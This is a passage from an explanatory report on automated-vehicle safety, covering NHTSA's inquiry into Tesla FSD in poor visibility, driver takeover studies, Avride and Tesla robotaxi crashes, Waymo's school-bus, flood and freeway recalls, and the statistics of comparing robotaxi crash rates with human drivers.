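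NHTSA then sent Tesla a 24-question letter on 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and how many real hazards the system missed as a result. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because of the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. NHTSA also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public.

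Radar would give the car a sensor that glare does not affect. A human supervisor is a weaker backup in these conditions, because low sun that blinds a forward camera can dazzle the driver too.

### Tesla's reply and its safety figures

Most of Tesla's reply is secret. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its first response permanently, arguing that competitors could use them and that "nefarious actors" could smear its brand. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon counting", which processes camera data to eliminate the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know which cars had the updated detection system. It has since asked for the test results behind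 the photon-counting claim, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer that and seven other questions.

In its manuals, Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive, but its advertising has been less cautious. The July letter quotes posts in which the company wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In an earlier email, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected to a feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers, because a level 2 system needs a driver who can monitor it continuously.

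Tesla's main defence is its overall crash record. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's count as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America with FSD engaged, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla has claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman calls this "marketing puffery" and points out that the average car in the comparison is more than 12 years old. Newer cars have better brakes and crash-avoidance features whether or not they can steer themselves.

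Tesla has since published narrower comparisons as part of its case for European approval. EVwire reports reductions in major collisions in 2025 of 44.7 percent on highways, 68.8 percent on arterial roads, 49.6 percent on urban roads and 40.3 percent on local streets. Separating the road types removes one source of bias, and the reductions are well below the 86 percent that "seven times fewer" implies. But drivers still choose when to use FSD, and they may switch it off in the weather NHTSA is investigating. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard also reports no collisions caused by FSD in 793,000 miles of European testing. This is weak evidence about serious crashes, because at the company's North American rate only about one in seven tests of that length would include a major collision.

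All these figures measure FSD and its driver together. When a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the mile still counts as safe for FSD, so the figures cannot show how often the software would have crashed alone. FSD could also have a defect that appears in fog or glare, even if its average over billions of miles is good.

The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2025) separately opened an audit of late crash reports, which Tesla blamed on a data-collection problem it said it had fixed. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal US crashes in which companies reported that one of Tesla's two assistance systems was engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the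 causes.

### How quickly and how well people take over

When a driving system improves, the person supervising it can become less attentive, which can cancel the safety gain. Suppose a hypothetical car needs its driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the driver succeeds 99 times in 100. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. If an update reduces the need for intervention to once every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and succeeds only 90 times in 100, the car still crashes once every 100,000 miles.

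Experiments give some idea of how long people need to take over from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) and asked them at intervals to take back control in non-emergency conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

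A car at 70 mph covers 31.3 metres per second, so it travels

31.3 × 4.6 ≈ 144 metres

before the median watching driver has control, and about 191 metres before the median reader does. Stopping at 6 metres per second squared takes another 82 metres. In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, a driver who waits for an alert will reach an obstacle before taking control.

People respond faster when they have to, so they would take less time than this in an emergency. But a fast response is often a poor one. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, drivers had either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle on a motorway. Those with 5 seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking hard more often. Zhang and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found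 that people took over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual alert. Tesla's removal of the chime is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds, unless the chime had sounded so often that drivers ignored it.

Most of these experiments understate the risk of level 2 systems because they give the driver a clear request to take over, and a level 2 driver may get none. Victor and colleagues (2018), working with Volvo, tested that situation on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Participants supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it. They had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But many expected the car to deal with the obstacle,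 and an attention monitor that tracks eyes and hands cannot detect that expectation.

Crashes on public roads are consistent with the track result. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's older system, Autopilot, had allegedly been in use, and in April 2024 described a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. In a later crash, in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, the driver may not have been looking at all when a Tesla entered a closed freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

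Monitoring drivers improves their attention. Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) found that in-cab alarms cut fatigue events among commercial drivers by about two-thirds, and by more when employers followed up each event. However, one of the researchers worked for the alarms' manufacturer, and the result is for fatigue events, not crashes. Strong evidence also shows that some driver assistance prevents crashes. Cicchino (2017) found that cars with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking struck another vehicle from behind about half as often as cars without them. Unlike emergency braking, which acts when the driver fails to, FSD relies on the driver to correct its mistakes.

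It is still unclear whether level 2 driving with good monitoring reduces crashes any further. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence of such a benefit in Nissan and BMW cars. That year it also tested the safeguards, including driver monitoring, of 14 partial automation systems and rated 11 of them poor. The crash data therefore included few cars with the kind of monitoring that might help. Tesla's comparisons by road type suggest a benefit, but independent researchers would need the underlying data to separate the effect of FSD from drivers' choices about when to use it.

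### Avride's trained operators

Automated cars also crash when the person watching is a paid, trained operator rather than a private driver. Avride, an Austin company, offers rides in its automated cars through the Uber app, and has carried the public in Dallas since 3 December 2025. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since December 2025, all with an operator in the driver's seat. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane.

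Only one of the crash reports mentions an operator trying to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the incidents (Carrier Management, 2026). The list of crashes also leaves out those that operators prevented, and without a count of those, nobody outside the company can work out what share of errors its operators catch.

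In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), attributes the defect to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres that the software could carry out "with high confidence". The car could veer or merge with so little warning that the operator had no time to prevent a collision, even if the indicator was on. An operator can correct a slow drift out of lane, but a sudden swerve towards a car alongside leaves even an attentive operator less time than the quickest takeover needs.

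Avride responded with software updates between January and March 2026 that limited sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the system identified a conflict. These restrictions resemble a guard, but they help only when the system detects the other vehicle. Avride did not say whether they use separate sensors. Another update warns the operator of a likely collision. The filing refers to 21 incidents between December and April, five more than NHTSA listed when it opened the case.

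### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. At first, human monitors rode in the front passenger seat, where they could stop the car but could not easily steer it. By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The total includes crashes that other drivers may have caused.

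Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June 2026, according to a company shareholder update cited in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026). Dividing that mileage by the 14 crashes would make the crash rate look misleadingly good, because the mileage covers several cities and four more months than the crash count. Comparing the 14 crashes with Tesla's major-collision rate for FSD would be equally wrong, because federal rules also require reports of much milder crashes.

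Tesla has already begun removing the monitors. Its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) announced rides without them in Dallas and Houston in April, and by July Tesla's cars had carried customers 380,000 miles with no monitor on board, according to CTV News. The company's head of AI software said there had been no "notable" incident in those miles, and that any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Tesla does not define "notable", but even if the claim is accepted, the distance is too short to show much about safety. At the rate Tesla reports for FSD with a driver, 380,000 miles would produce 0.07 major collisions on average. A fleet with ten times that rate would still have about an even chance of having none over the same distance.

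## Waymo robotaxis at stopped school buses and flooded roads

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs level 4 robotaxis that carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat. By late 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas and provided about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But between September 2025 and November 2026 they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed roadworks, often after the company had announced a repair.

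### How a software release moved cars past school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the left side past the stop arm. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* That may explain why the car set off, but not why it kept going once it reached the side with the stop arm.

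NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that they had passed other stopped school buses. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 passes. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

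Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Using these predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

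The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour in earlier versions of the software. The fault came from combining the rule with the new predictions, so engineers who checked each part separately could easily have missed it. The software was also wrong to weigh the duty to stop against the courtesy of getting out of the way, because the law on school buses has no exception for drivers who think they are in the way.

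| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First pass that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| 5–17 November | A corrected version reaches every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after a wrong answer from remote assistance |
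| 6 November | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall worked |

### Why an update can spread or repair a fault at once

Human drivers make mistakes separately, and correcting one driver does not correct the others. Waymo's cars run shared software, so a faulty release introduces the same error into thousands of them within days or weeks, and a fix reaches them just as fast. Waymo's correction took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and the recall it filed three weeks later required no further work on the cars.

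A company can limit the spread of a fault by releasing software to a few cars first, but a small trial will often miss a rare fault. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to this one between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one per 1.2 million miles. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars, so each drove roughly 1,000 miles a week, and a trial with 100 cars would have covered 100,000 miles. If citations occur independently, the chance of at least one during a week's trial is

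1 − e^(−100,000 ÷ 1,200,000) ≈ 8 percent

With the whole fleet running the same software, there would be one or two citations a week. Some illegal passes go unrecorded, so the fault was more common than the citations indicate. A trial would have been more likely to reveal it if Waymo had looked for passes in the cars' own data. A more efficient check would be to test each new release on recorded encounters with school buses before any car uses it on the road.

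A corrected version of the software also needs testing, and the faulty version stays on the road in the meantime unless the company restricts its cars. The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on 24 November whether it had done so. The 12 January pass of a stopped school bus happened at 7:55 a.m., so Waymo was operating at those times by then.

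### The wrong answer on 12 January

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district counted five more passes in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The best-documented pass came in January, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account that draws on video from the scene.

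The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, but nobody was hit.

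Cruise's remote workers had only seconds to respond in San Francisco. In Austin the car was stationary and could have waited, so a wrong answer did harm that a late one would not have done. The NTSB has not explained why the worker said "No" or how likely the car's own software thought it was that the signals were active. Suppose the software put that probability at 90 percent, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95 times in 100. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is the share of all "No" answers that are wrong:

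(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Even with workers who are right 99 times in 100, the risk would be about 8 percent. The 1 percent threshold used earlier may be too strict here, because most illegal passes hurt nobody, but 8 percent is still too high when waiting for children to board causes only a short delay. If the software had initially put the probability at only 10 percent, the worker's "No" would have reduced it to about 0.6 percent, and driving on would have been easier to defend. A safer design would combine the worker's answer with the car's own estimate and ask a second person when the two disagree.

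Remote assistance can also run out of capacity. When a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for help from overloaded staff. GSMinfo reports that there were nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. If cars are designed to request help more often, there must be enough staff to respond, because a stationary car can also cause harm.

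Regulators had doubts about remote assistance before the January pass. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria its software and remote staff used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus. California has since adopted standards for remote staff, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

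Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. This lends some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, who also break this law, but one encounter isn't enough to estimate rates. A fair comparison needs the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on similar roads. In its December letter, NHTSA requested the number of encounters for every car.

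### Did the recall work?

Waymo robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses into spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one doing so in Austin on 25 March, while children were boarding. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a completed recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

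The finding is serious, but it does not prove that the repair failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year has passed since the repair. Even if the repair had halved the rate of passes, most would still have happened after it. The January pass also had a different immediate cause. Waymo's correction stopped the software from treating courtesy to priority vehicles as more important than waiting for a bus, and it could have worked perfectly without preventing a wrong answer from Michigan. In that case the recall was too narrow, because it fixed only one cause of illegal passes.

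Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can cite only passes that someone reports or a camera records.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but kept driving, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported.

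The car detected the danger but responded too weakly. Slowing down and moving closer, as the National Academies recommend for an unidentified object, works badly with a flood. The water's surface can hide its depth at any distance, and a car that drives in may be unable to get out. The car should have stopped or turned back while still on dry road.

The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how a car would respond to deep water. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May, when NHTSA told it in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to describe the remedy in an amended report.

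The temporary measure depended on timely weather warnings. On 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, and another empty car got stuck in deep water, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. That day, a local journalist rode through several flooded streets before her Waymo car stopped and left her stranded. The company suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

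In San Francisco, Waymo tracked a storm on 18 November 2026 and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. The company then suspended the service. The following week, it suspended service before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Suspending service is a sound fallback when the forecast is accurate, but in a sudden local flood each car still has to detect the water and stop in time.

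### Closed freeways

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The software's priorities were also at fault when Waymo cars first passed stopped school buses. The May incidents also show how identical software repeats an error across several cars, whereas a human driver would usually make it alone.

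Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed a car that might be in one. That last change is useful because it applies even when the software has not confirmed a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the update started.

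On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman confirmed the order and said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

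The order is narrower than the suspension that ended Cruise's driverless service in California, because Waymo may still carry passengers on ordinary streets. It will stay in force until Waymo shows that its fixes work, including around emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety when people are working on foot in the closed lanes. The DMV had good reason to demand proof this time, because Waymo had already returned to freeways once with a fix that failed.

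### The child in Santa Monica

No one has shown that the software malfunctioned in the collision on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo car braked but hit her, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries.

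Waymo said the child suddenly entered the road from behind an SUV, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported. The company also said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the car reacted very well once it could see her.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before it struck a child near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver in those conditions expects a child to step out from behind a car.

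A rough calculation from Waymo's own figures suggests that a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just before it reached the girl, if it had braked equally hard over the same distance. With constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. For a car slowing from 17 to 6 mph, that difference is 17² − 6² = 253, so a car could stop within the same distance from √253, or about 15.9 mph. The margin is thin, given that the speeds are rounded and the calculation assumes the girl would have appeared at the same distance.

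The 15 mph zone ended 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, a distance the car covered in less than two seconds. There were still children and queued cars beyond the zone. Staying at 15 mph to the end of the queue would have added a few seconds to the trip, so the car's speed was probably lawful but a little too high for the conditions. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

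## How a robotaxi is shown to be safe enough

Despite its faults around school buses, floodwater and roadworks, Waymo has a good crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. A record like that takes years to build, so a company needs some other basis for first putting its cars on the road. It usually relies on a safety case, and countries differ on who has to see it.

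### The crash record

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and compares them with police records of crashes involving human drivers.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

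The last column gives the approximate range of reductions reasonably compatible with the data. These ranges are based on the published counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

The top row is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's figures for the end of 2025 also imply three crashes, after 170.7 million miles. Waymo may have been lucky to have no fourth crash in the next 100 million miles, since the chance of that was about one in six at the earlier rate. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo classes a possible serious crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

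The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the expected 169, and these now make up about half of the fleet's injury crashes. All the counts include crashes that the other driver caused.

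The most recent peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95 percent interval of 87 to 99 percent. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes were 92 percent lower for pedestrians and 82 percent lower for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The fleet's mileage has since grown almost fivefold, and these percentages have barely changed.

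The best outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded body that had found little benefit from partial automation. It counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

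The researchers had to judge which incidents a human driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22 percent of 736 incidents involving automated cars from all companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. If they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's crash rate would double to 2.56 per million miles, which is still 37 percent below the human rate.

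Both comparisons depend on mileage data from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but without mileage it cannot show whether the overall crash rate fell.

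### Choosing a fair human benchmark

Waymo starts with state crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It then weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

The weighting can change the result a lot. Suppose a city has 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and that people drive 20 percent of their miles downtown while robotaxis drive 70 percent of theirs there.

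Citywide human rate: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

Matched human rate: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

A robotaxi fleet with 2 injury crashes per million miles would be 38 percent below the citywide rate and 68 percent below the matched rate. The matched comparison is fairer because downtown streets are harder for everyone, but it requires an accurate map of where people crash.

San Francisco deserves the closest scrutiny. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, which is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes in the city, but it also counted crashes without injuries. Waymo's weighting towards dangerous streets may explain some of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but warned that the sample was small.

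A robotaxi company's crash rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles per mile, rather than crashes per mile. When two cars collide, police record one crash, but each car has been in a crash, and a robotaxi company records a crash whenever one of its cars is in it. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing the company's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the company look much worse than it is.

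Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day when it compares its cars with human drivers, because its traffic data are annual averages. None of its current cities gets much snow, so its record is not evidence of how safely its cars drive in snow.

### Objections to the comparison

Police records miss an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes because people don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. The estimate is national, and critics could reasonably doubt that it holds in the five areas where Waymo applies it. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower.

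A more common complaint, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that the human-driven cars in the comparison are older, so the result mostly measures the value of automatic braking. Koopman made the same complaint about Tesla's figures. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested it using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injury, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Insurers have money at stake in getting claims right, though a study made with Waymo is not fully independent.

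The average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many people would want a robotaxi to do better than that. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But if careful drivers had half the average rate, or about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64 percent lower. To match Waymo, they would need a rate less than a fifth of the average.

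Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which reduces the number of people who could be injured. But their airbags work whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent.

Waymo's safety evidence is still limited by where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) notes that they use only roads the company has mapped in advance. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. It therefore does not support letting the cars return to the freeways from which California has barred them.

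Koopman argues that company dashboards can be publicity that plays down unusual failures. The school-bus cases support him, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child still adds to the count of crash-free miles. Crash rates measure harm that has already happened, so a dangerous behavior may take years to appear in them.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles reveal little about them. Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, explained the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit on r, which is the earlier 3/T rule with miles in place of hours:

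e^(−rn) = 0.05

r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The US death rate that they used was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet that wants to demonstrate a lower rate must therefore drive

3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. NHTSA estimated the rate at 1.20 for 2024, which reduces the distance to 250 million miles. For the first half of 2025 its estimate was 1.06, which raises it to 283 million.

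Waymo has driven about that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) reported that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Better driving by the Waymo cars seems unlikely to have prevented either death. But the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to include these two.

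Each death raises the number of miles needed.

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 525 million |

With two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles, almost twice the national rate. With none, it would be 1.1, slightly below the 2024 rate and slightly above the rate for early 2025. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths. It is adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so if no one else dies, it could reach the 525 million it needs in a little over a year.

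The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It counts a death once even if the crash involved several vehicles, which makes the comparison too strict on a single fleet. It also covers rural highways and freeways, where conditions are very different from those on city streets. For now, Waymo's result for serious injuries, which includes deaths, is better evidence.

### Why software changes complicate the count

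Many versions of Waymo's software drove the 271 million miles. The company pools their data because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each part, and it points out that studies of automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's service has affected safety so far, but it is less useful for judging how safe the current version is to ride in.

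Suppose a new release runs on the whole fleet for three months, or 50 million miles. At the usual rate, Waymo would expect about 34 injury crashes. If the release were a fifth more dangerous, it would expect 40, but such a count varies by about 6 either way by chance, so Waymo could easily miss the increase. The total would also remain far below the human benchmark of nearly 190. If the release had no deaths over the same distance, that would show only that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, which is five times the national rate in 2024.

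Mileage from old releases is still relevant if the new one differs little, but the August 2025 release that affected school buses shows that this can't be assumed. Waymo says it assesses each new configuration against fixed criteria before release, then uses its crash record to check whether that process works.

### Three standards for three kinds of evidence

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops responding. Engineers list what each malfunction could do, then grade it by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether the driver could still control the car. The grade, an automotive version of the integrity levels described earlier, sets how rigorously they must design and test the part. Engineers can't count on a driver's help in a robotaxi, so many malfunctions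 need a stricter grade than in an ordinary car.

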